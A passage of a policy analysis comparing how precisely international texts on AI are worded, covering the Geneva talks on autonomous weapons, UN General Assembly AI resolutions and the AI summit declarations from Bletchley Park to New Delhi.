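Two paragraphs later, the text listed measures for exercising control, such as limits on where and how long a weapon may operate. The dispute here was over flexible wording, in Linos and Pegram's sense. Bangladesh complained that "include inter alia", "can limit" and "taking into account" risked "turning essential safeguards into options". Canada said that it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The Red Cross considered them a minimum and warned that making them optional would make them meaningless. It also wanted to restore a limit, dropped since the December text, on the number of engagements (how many times a weapon may attack on its own).

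### Joining consensus with a statement on the record

Before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate said Turkey was ready to join the consensus, then read out its interpretation of the text. The United Nations transcript lists six paragraphs in which the draft used the word "must". Turkey understood "must" in those paragraphs to reflect existing obligations and to apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

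Turkey's statement matters most for legal reviews of new weapons, a duty under Additional Protocol I of 1977, which Turkey has not joined. The December text used "should" for these reviews, but by the last evening the paragraph on them was one of the six with "must". A reader could conclude that all 128 parties, including those outside the protocol, now accept a duty to review new weapons. Evidence of such acceptance can, over time, help establish customary law, which binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Turkey ruled out this reading of its own acceptance by recording that this acceptance did not acknowledge any settled customary rule.

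The delegation added that "control and human judgement" created no new legal standard, that nobody should read the phrase as requiring constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. The chair promised to put the statement on the record.

Such interpretive statements are easy for all sides to accept. Turkey avoided blocking a report that most governments wanted, and the others avoided reopening six paragraphs. The word "must" stayed in, but for Turkey it means roughly what it meant before, and any government that later cites the report as proof of a new duty will have to address the statement. Such a statement doesn't bind the other parties or change what "must" means for them. But a reader who scores only the report's text, without the statement, will overestimate what the parties agreed to.

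Statements can also make a text more precise. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without intervention by a human operator. A second sentence appears to exclude weapons that a person has aimed at a specific target or "specific group of targets". In the debate on this paragraph, also transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called the exception a loophole. Bangladesh feared that a machine could pick its own victims within a "specific group", and preferred "a group of specific targets".

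The chair kept his wording but recorded an understanding that closed much of the gap. Under it, the people planning or carrying out the attack must themselves have determined the group, such as a particular formation. If they set only a category and the machine decides which objects belong to it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. He also recorded that a system is judged by its capability, not by the purpose it was designed for. These understandings are clearer than the sentence they explain, but they are easier to overlook and have less authority than the text of the report.

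### Is the 2026 text more precise than the 2019 principles?

The 2026 report is plainly more precise than the 2019 principles about what the weapons are, because it includes a definition and the principles had none. The parties took years to agree on that definition, though they call it a working characterisation and reserve the right to change it.

The drafts have also become more specific about the human role. The closest 2019 principle scored zero. Under the December text, states should ensure human judgement and control by limiting the types of targets and the duration and area of an operation, preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and making sure that they can deactivate it in time. Those sentences score two each, for the actor and the act. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the final report also specifies how states exercise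 control and with what measures, so it probably scores about the same, although Bangladesh and the Red Cross disliked how optional some of the measures sounded.

Legal reviews went from two points to three in the December text, because states should carry them out before they deploy a weapon. ("Should" instead of "must" makes a duty less binding, but the act is equally clear, so it costs nothing on this test.)

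The third question, about thresholds, is hardly ever answered. The Red Cross pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time for an autonomous weapon's operation, and argued that because they were already so general, they should be compulsory. No outside body checks compliance either. Under the December text, states investigate and report on incidents through their own "internal mechanisms".

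Between the two texts, the group's 2023 report concluded that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Naming states as responsible is an improvement, but the conclusion only requires them to obey law that already binds them. Much of the 2026 report also restates existing obligations. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law was fully applicable, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of control.

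The parties agreed on more precise wording over seven years of strict consensus, which is evidence against the view that a veto always produces vague wording. They did so mainly where reluctant governments could describe the result as a restatement of their existing obligations. They made little progress on how much human control is enough, a question whose answer would restrict some armed forces more than others.

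### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The September report left the next step to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that France and Germany were among them but Britain was not. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, 55% of the total and enough to win a simple majority vote if the convention had allowed one. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous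 weapons* put the number in favour of binding rules at 98.

Governments came to the conference with different aims:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year.
- Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the responsible committee, offered a slower timetable. As Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported, his draft mandate of 23 October provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028.
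- Britain had called in September for a new mandate with broad support that would preserve the consensus.
- China supported developing rules within the convention, under a mandate acceptable to all.
- Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".
- The United States also resisted a commitment to binding rules. Its own policy, a Pentagon directive from 2023 that was under revision, requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force.

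Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday of the talks. A clear majority then backed a protocol by 2028, and Løvold tracked the proposal over the last two days.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing humanitarian law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
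| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the convention is already a framework with protocols under it. The phrase may have appealed because its meaning was unclear. By 2:00 the pro-treaty governments had given up the word "protocol", which left no assurance that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. Delegates murmured that the head of the Russian delegation had said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to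 any negotiations.

Løvold supports a treaty, and the last hours took place behind closed doors, so the exact order of concessions rests largely on his account. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the Guardian, also reports the outcome, attributes the weaker mandate to Russian objections, and quotes the phrase "to elaborate by consensus". Løvold holds the United States responsible as well, though the objections he reports from the early hours of Saturday are Russian.

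Unlike most of September's cuts, these changes made the text vaguer. Anyone could have checked in 2028 whether the parties had produced a draft protocol, but it is much harder to judge whether they have failed to elaborate an instrument whose legal status is unsettled and whose content is unspecified.

Despite the all-night argument over the verb, losing "negotiate" seems less damaging than losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions". In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty, so diplomats who wish to can treat elaborating as negotiating. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas "an instrument" can be almost anything.

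The majority's concessions make sense because the expert group's mandate was ending, and if the talks had broken down without a new one, the convention would have had no process on autonomous weapons. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that taking the issue to other forums would be counterproductive, which suggests that it did not want the process to end either. The majority might have used this to bargain harder, especially as 163 states had just voted for a resolution on the subject in New York. Instead, it agreed to wording that Russia would accept.

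### An empty agreement or a foothold

Campaigners thought the consensus rule had stripped the text of substance. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years", in a statement that Løvold quotes. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the result cast doubt on whether the negotiating framework was viable. Løvold concluded that governments serious about the problem would have to address it elsewhere.

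In den Bosch had made the opposite case in September, when he presented the expert group's report. He called the report a "monumental result" and told delegations that their concessions were "not a loss". He argued that the convention lets states with different security interests and technical capabilities deal with each other directly, and that the report put them in a stronger position than ever. Britain's delegate took the consensus as proof of the convention's continuing value. Schialer, who would later have to find a mandate, saw a solid foundation for further work. None of them was commenting on the November text, but their argument also applies to it. The 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. Russia and the United States are still taking part in the talks, and the parties could still adopt the result as a binding protocol.

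News agencies' reports differed in the same way. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, said the efforts had run aground. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, said countries had agreed to open a path towards an agreement.

Some of the treaty's supporters have both criticized the text as weak and endorsed it as a basis for negotiations. During the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, because anything less would undo their progress. Two days after the group adopted a weaker text, Human Rights Watch called the report a "sufficient foundation" for negotiations. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result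 was well below its expectations, then called the same result a solid basis. These positions can be consistent, since a government can think a text poor and still prefer to build on it rather than start again, and calling it worthless would have weakened the case for a negotiating mandate. But the readiness to accept a weak text in September also gave the reluctant governments some indication of how the majority might behave in November.

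The chair's case depends on whether Russia and the United States will eventually accept something they now reject. It counts in the convention's favour that both governments let through a definition and a list of control measures, since they may find it harder to disown wording they helped to write. But the words "by consensus" stayed in every draft from 2:00 onwards, so either country can block the finished instrument or stop it from becoming a protocol. In exchange for continued participation, the pro-treaty governments gave up the parts of the mandate that would have let them judge, by a certain date, whether that participation was worthwhile.

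In March 2026, In den Bosch himself warned that technological developments could overtake the talks (bdnews24, 2026). Armies are already using autonomous weapons, and the longer the talks take, the more armies will have a system that a precise rule might force them to change or give up.

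## UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, with and without a vote

Governments that cannot outvote Russia in Geneva can do so at the UN General Assembly in New York, which passes some of its resolutions on AI by consensus and others by majority. Nearly the same states therefore produce texts under both rules. All of these resolutions are recommendations to governments, but the Assembly can also instruct UN staff and create its own bodies. These powers seem to affect the precision of its texts more than voting does.

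| Subject | Date | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI (78/265) | 21 March 2024 | No vote |
| AI capacity building (78/311) | 1 July 2024 | No vote |
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue (79/325) | 26 August 2025 | No vote |
| Autonomous weapons (78/241) | 22 December 2023 | 152 in favour |
| Autonomous weapons (79/62) | 2 December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 |
| Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 1 December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 |
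| AI in the military domain (79/239) | 2024 | Voted, with the United States for and Russia against |
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | 1 December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 1 December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the tallies for December 2025. The figure of 152 for autonomous weapons comes from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists the states that opposed the 2024 text on these weapons or abstained.

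Resolutions on weapons go through two votes, one in the Assembly's disarmament committee and another in the full Assembly some weeks later, and campaigners often quote the earlier one. The 156 votes in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* are from the committee on 6 November 2025. Three and a half weeks later the full Assembly gave the same text 164. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the vote of October 2026, which must also be a committee figure because the full Assembly votes on these texts in December. At the same stage, then, support rose by seven in a year. (For the 2025 committee vote on military AI, published counts differ between 163 and 166.)

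The United States proposed the March 2024 resolution, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) by the German broadcaster DW. The record of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) shows that members adopted the resolution without a vote, although DW called the vote unanimous and the American ambassador said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". About 70 members had neither proposed nor co-sponsored the text and only had to stay silent for it to pass. In July, China led a resolution on capacity building (helping poorer countries to develop and use AI).

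The resolutions adopted by consensus cover civilian AI, while those put to a vote cover military AI, where governments disagree more. Any difference in wording between the two groups could come from the subject rather than the decision rule.

### Instructions to the UN and requests to governments

In the March 2024 resolution, the Assembly encouraged states and others to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", as quoted in IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. This wording gets one point on the five-question test, for naming states. Any government with an AI strategy, or a committee working on one, is already developing such an approach.

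The resolutions that went to a vote score hardly better when they address governments. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons calls on the parties to the Geneva convention to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument". The parties are a definite group, but "work towards" makes the act unclear, so the call also gets one point. The military AI resolution urges states to "pursue national, regional, subregional and global efforts" to address opportunities and challenges, and this gets one point too.

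The nuclear resolution scores slightly higher. In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. I give it one point for a clear actor, because only nuclear-armed states have such systems, and one for a clear act. The second point is generous, because a general with ninety seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably satisfy the requirement for human control.

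| Sentence | Rule | Who has to act | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop governance "approaches and frameworks" (2024) | No vote | States and others | 1 |
| Support the scientific panel if "in a position to do so" (2025) | No vote | States and donors | 0 |
| Complete the elements on autonomous weapons (2025) | Vote | Parties to the convention | 1 |
| Pursue "efforts" on military AI (2025) | Vote | States | 1 |
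| Keep human control of nuclear command (2025) | Vote | Nuclear-armed states | 2 |
| Publish one scientific report a year (2025) | No vote | The panel | 5 |
| Disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated (2025) | No vote | Candidates for the panel | 4 |
| Hold a three-day meeting on military AI in 2026 (2025) | Vote | UN staff | 5 |

Under either rule, sentences on what governments should do score between zero and two, while those on what UN staff, panel members or candidates should do score four or five. The pattern is clear, but the eight sentences were hand-picked and are not a representative sample.

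The military AI meeting shows how exact the Assembly can be. The resolution set the meeting's length, year and city, listed who could attend, and required the UN's disarmament office to send a written summary to the committee at its next session. Before the vote, the committee's secretary read out an estimated cost of $77,600, including $2,400 for a sound technician and a recording operator, according to an automatic transcript, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025). *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026.

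Officials need instructions of this kind before they can arrange a meeting. The difference also has a political cause. A government gives up very little by agreeing to a meeting or a panel, so even a reluctant one has little need for vague wording.

### What a vote protects

Voting lets sponsors keep sentences that some governments dislike. A state that objects to a phrase can ask for a separate vote on the paragraph, but it will probably lose. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, members voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 autonomous weapons text. No paragraph drew more than five votes against in the full Assembly, and all eleven stayed in.

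The voted texts keep some content that consensus tends to remove. Russia complained that the military AI text applied human rights law to military uses of AI, the same broad reading of the law that Israel resisted in Geneva. The autonomous weapons text notes the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. These sentences take a side on a disputed question, but they don't make the texts more precise, because no government can tell from them what it has to change.

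Several critics of the military AI text complained that it was vague. Belarus objected that it didn't clearly define its key concepts. Iran called "responsible application" ambiguous. Russia said that "responsible use" rested on criteria unknown to humanitarian law, and wanted to know what status the report of the 2026 meeting would have and how participants would approve it. All three had other reasons to oppose the text or abstain, and Russia also thought it exaggerated the risks of AI. But their criticism of "responsible" was fair, because the majority adopted the word without saying how to measure it.

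### Why sponsors soften a text they could pass anyway

The sponsors of the military AI text softened it even though they could have lost fifty votes and still passed it. The Netherlands, which sponsored it with South Korea, told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national approaches. It therefore proposed a "gradual step by step approach" and did not "presume a fixed endpoint".

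General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, which carry more weight the more governments support them. Sponsors therefore bargain as though they needed far more votes than the rules require, which gives the last few dozen hesitant states some of the influence that a veto would give them.

The autonomous weapons resolutions became softer between 2024 and 2025. Stop Killer Robots reported in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* that the 2024 text mandated talks in New York open to all states. In May 2025, 96 states attended them. The 2025 text encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", with no place, date or format. On the five-question test, the score fell from three points (who, what and when) to one. The sponsors, led by Austria, also did not ask for negotiations to begin, which Stop Killer Robots found "extremely disappointing".

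Winning votes may not have been the only motive. Stop Killer Robots read the 2025 text as an attempt to support the Geneva expert group without prejudging its outcome. If so, the Geneva veto weakened a General Assembly text to which it did not formally apply. The majority could have outvoted the objectors in the Assembly, but would have held back to avoid upsetting the Geneva talks, where the objectors could block agreement.

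The softer text drew seven abstentions, down from 15. Eight of the countries that abstained in 2024, including India, Ukraine and the three Baltic states, neither abstained nor voted against it. But votes against rose from three to six, as the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

Softer wording probably could not have kept US support for the military AI resolution, because the United States objected to where the text might lead. It voted for the resolution in 2024 but opposed the 2025 version, which asked for little more than a three-day meeting. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

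The nuclear resolution got 118 votes on the day that the military AI text got 167. Its subject, rather than its blunt wording, probably explains most of the gap, because a general resolution on reducing nuclear danger got 117 votes in the same session, with 50 against. Many states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons and are wary of any text about them.

### How the scientific panel lost a declaration

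In September 2024, the Assembly decided in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and begin a global dialogue on governing it. Governments then had to settle the design of both, in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists an initial "zero draft" and four revisions between March and July 2025.

CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* summarise the two earliest versions of the resolution. The United Nations' second revision, *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), is available in full, as are its third and fourth revisions. The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

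| Version | Who chooses the panel | What should follow from the Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Co-chairs' summaries |
| First revision, 15 May | A 20-person committee, half of it elected by states, appoints 40 members | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Assembly appoints 40 from the Secretary-General's list | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
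| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | An Assembly resolution before the review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, with at most two per affiliation | Negotiations on a declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | The same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The last column is the clearest case of a text becoming vaguer. Under the third revision, anyone could have checked whether the Assembly had adopted a resolution on AI governance before the review. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which need not take any particular form. The word "negotiations" disappeared between July and August, as "negotiate" would in Geneva fifteen months later. However, the planned outcome shrank to a chapter,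 grew back into a resolution and then shrank again. The drafters seem to have been looking for something that nobody would block, but the drafts don't show who objected.

Other cuts limited what the panel can do without making its mandate vaguer. The first revision included a Plenary on AI, a standing body of the Assembly that would have met twice a year, and the second dropped it. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduces part of the zero draft, which had the panel assess AI's "capabilities" and identify "model biases". Neither phrase is in the final text, which has the panel summarise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel's report must also be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

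Some provisions became more precise during the same talks. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The third made disclosure mandatory, although it dropped the mention of "potential and perceived" conflicts. In the third revision, the exclusion of military AI applied to the resolution itself. The fourth extended it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, which prevented the experts from taking up the subject themselves. Consensus can produce very exact wording when a reluctant government wants a clear limit.

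The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but it voted to appoint the members in February 2026, according to the United Nations Information Center. Agreeing on the rules for choosing experts had evidently not settled which experts to appoint. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029.

For the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the resolution provided for a summary by the two co-chairs rather than a negotiated text. The military AI meeting a month earlier had a similar arrangement, with UN staff writing the summary. A summary avoids a fight over wording because its writers can report a disagreement without resolving it. For the same reason, it commits no government to anything. The consultations on common understandings come only with the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027.

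### When the states that matter vote no

The main objection to voting is that a majority can say more but may lose the support of the states whose conduct matters. The 2025 votes strongly support this objection. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed all three military texts, and China abstained on autonomous weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the nuclear text: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly all of the 118 votes in favour therefore came from governments with no nuclear command system to keep under human control.

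The consensus texts have not secured much from those states either. The March 2024 resolution had American and Chinese support, but it calls for "approaches and frameworks" that both countries already had. Yes votes can also be reversed. The United States changed sides on military AI within a year, after a change of president, and could change back. Still, a vote shows where each government stands, whereas adoption by consensus conceals which governments were reluctant.

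A large majority might also put pressure on the objectors over time, as campaigners hope, but there is little sign of this so far. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest autonomous weapons text, and a month later Russia still got the wording it wanted in Geneva.

The objection is weaker when the UN can do the work itself. The scientific panel can publish its annual report even if the US or Russian government dislikes it, and no government has to change its behaviour first. But the panel works from existing research, so what it can report about frontier AI will depend heavily on what a few American and Chinese companies choose to publish.

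## The AI summit declarations, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Most companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, so an agreement on these models needs both governments. In November 2023, the United Kingdom got both to endorse the same text at a summit at Bletchley Park, where about thirty countries discussed the safe development of frontier AI. South Korea hosted the second summit in 2024 with the UK as co-chair. France hosted the third in 2025 with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in 2026.

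### How a host collects endorsements

The host of each summit drafts a text, consults other governments and opens the result for endorsement. At international conferences, according to Worldcrunch, diplomats and experts usually negotiate for weeks, and only a few disputed passages remain in brackets by the time leaders arrive. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that the countries agreed to the declaration on the first of the summit's two days, so they had probably settled nearly all of it beforehand.

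On 2 December 2024, EU member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate the Paris summit statement, according to *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) from the Council of the European Union, where the member governments meet. They discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and received the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all of them had approved it by the evening of 6 February. Italy added a statement that it might not join one of the initiatives in the text, because too few details were available.

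After that, any substantive change to please one more government risked reopening the text with 27 others. Small changes were still possible. In the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the published statement, they only take note of discussions about AI governance in international forums. The 30 January draft in Transformer's *Leaked* already had the published wording, so the sentence apparently changed twice in two weeks. None of these papers identifies who wanted the changes.

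A summit host usually wants the leading AI powers to sign its declaration, so it has good reason to leave out anything they would refuse. This gives them a veto in practice, but only if the host values their signatures more than its own wording. France published its statement without the United States or the United Kingdom. A British government source complained about language the UK could not amend, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report.

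India gave priority to the number of signatories and delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to add more. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) quotes India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying, "We are just trying to maximise the number." More than 70 had signed by then, and he hoped to pass 80.

The delay didn't affect the wording. The 10 February draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) differs only in small corrections from the declaration that India published on 21 February. American or Chinese diplomats may have influenced the text before 10 February, or the Indian drafters may have guessed what they would accept. The public record doesn't show which, whereas in Geneva outsiders could often see who had objected to a phrase.

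### What the four texts commit governments to do about severe risk

For each text, the table gives the most precise government commitment on severe risk from frontier models and its score on the five-question test. The numbers of endorsers come from the published lists. Other counts differ slightly, partly because governments can join late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley text almost a year after the summit.

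| Summit | Endorsed by | Commitment on severe frontier risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | Cooperate to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act" | 1 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | 2 |
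| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or the UK | None | 0 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, the UK and China | None | 0 |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes the danger more starkly than any other declaration in the series, citing the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. That sentence would score zero on the five-question test because it doesn't ask anyone to do anything. But it put on record that the American and Chinese governments both took the possibility seriously, which the test cannot measure.

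The commitment that follows is much weaker. It scores one point, for the actor, and "as appropriate" qualifies "act", the only verb that might require a change of policy. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in a fairly short text. Another sentence, on developers' responsibility to test their most powerful systems, would score two, but it concerns companies, and only governments endorsed the declaration.

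In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and ministers from a larger group signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian Department of Industry published both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers were far more specific about what counts as a severe risk, naming models that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by replicating themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

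This pledge gets two points, for the actor and the date. "Plan" and "ambition" make the act optional, much as "shall make efforts to" does, although a lenient reader might still award a third point. Either way, outsiders could check the pledge in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, no proposals for thresholds and no new date.

In that statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its signatories, governments commended the two earlier summits and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk they mentioned. The New Delhi declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The passage closest to either subject is "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

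The declarations' wording on frontier risk became tighter between Bletchley Park and Seoul, then looser than it had been at Bletchley Park. Diplomats do not normally abandon agreed language so easily. In a UN negotiation, a government that wanted to drop "catastrophic" would probably have had to argue for removing it. A summit host can draft a declaration from scratch, so a commitment lapses unless the next host copies it.

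The text with the weakest commitments had the most endorsers, as Underdal's law predicts. Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all endorsed the New Delhi text, and wording acceptable to all of them is unlikely to require much. But four summit texts are too few to prove that the law explains the pattern. Seoul produced the most precise commitment without China and under a host that still wanted to discuss safety, and either factor could explain the precision.

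### Paris and New Delhi side by side

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. This makes the two texts useful to compare, since neither mentions severe frontier risk and they differ on other points.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" | "Advancing secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |
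| Regulation | "policy standards, in line with international frameworks"; "avoiding market concentration" | "industry-led voluntary measures"; "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |
| Global governance | Commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | "respecting national sovereignty"; no mention of the UN |
| Inclusion | "human rights based" AI; "gender equality, linguistic diversity" | Affordable access to AI; its potential to "uplift all sections of society" |
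| Sustainability | "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet" | "developing energy efficient AI systems" |

*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the American delegation reportedly disliked the Paris text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The New Delhi text contains almost none of this language, and the words "governance", "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" and "human rights" do not appear. "Voluntary" occurs once in the Paris statement and ten times in the New Delhi text, three of them with "non-binding".

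Despite the change of vocabulary, both texts support wider access to AI for poorer countries and some attention to its energy use. A government that objected to "sustainable" could accept "energy efficient", which also saves money. The commitment to UN governance had no such substitute and is absent from the later text. If any edits brought the United States back, they were most likely the removal of that commitment and the repeated assurance that everything is voluntary.

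The same administration nonetheless let the General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, which only required it not to object, whereas joining the Paris commitment would have required it to sign. A summit host that insists on every major power signing may therefore need a blander text than a UN consensus requires.

### Other reasons the refusals might have ended

The same US administration was in office for the Paris and New Delhi summits and its policy hardly changed, so a change in policy can't explain the contrast between them. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the US delegation recalled that Vice President JD Vance had used the previous summit to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign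 stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). A change in policy does explain the contrast with Seoul, where the previous administration had signed texts that promoted inclusivity, gender diversity and environmental sustainability.

The change of host is a more plausible explanation for why the US refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. In Paris, Vance attacked the EU's digital laws in front of European leaders, and refusing the statement was consistent with that wider dispute. With India, the US had something to gain. The two countries signed a bilateral declaration on the Friday of the New Delhi summit, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact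 Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. Having secured those agreements, the US gave up little by endorsing a harmless, general text as a courtesy to its host.

The agenda changed little between the French and Indian summits. France had already moved the discussion from safety to adoption and investment, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes New Delhi as more of a trade show than a policy conference. A further shift in that direction might have made the United States a little more comfortable, but the French agenda was already close to what Vance wanted.

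The wording probably mattered to the United States, and the bilateral agreements may have made signing more attractive. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also thought the content was decisive. She told AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". However, no published draft or statement shows that the United States asked for any particular change, so the argument that the wording mattered depends on how closely the deletions match its reported complaints.

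Wording explains much less about the United Kingdom's position. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the Paris text "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. The New Delhi declaration is worse by that standard, since it leaves out global governance and mentions security only in general terms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with in the Paris statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

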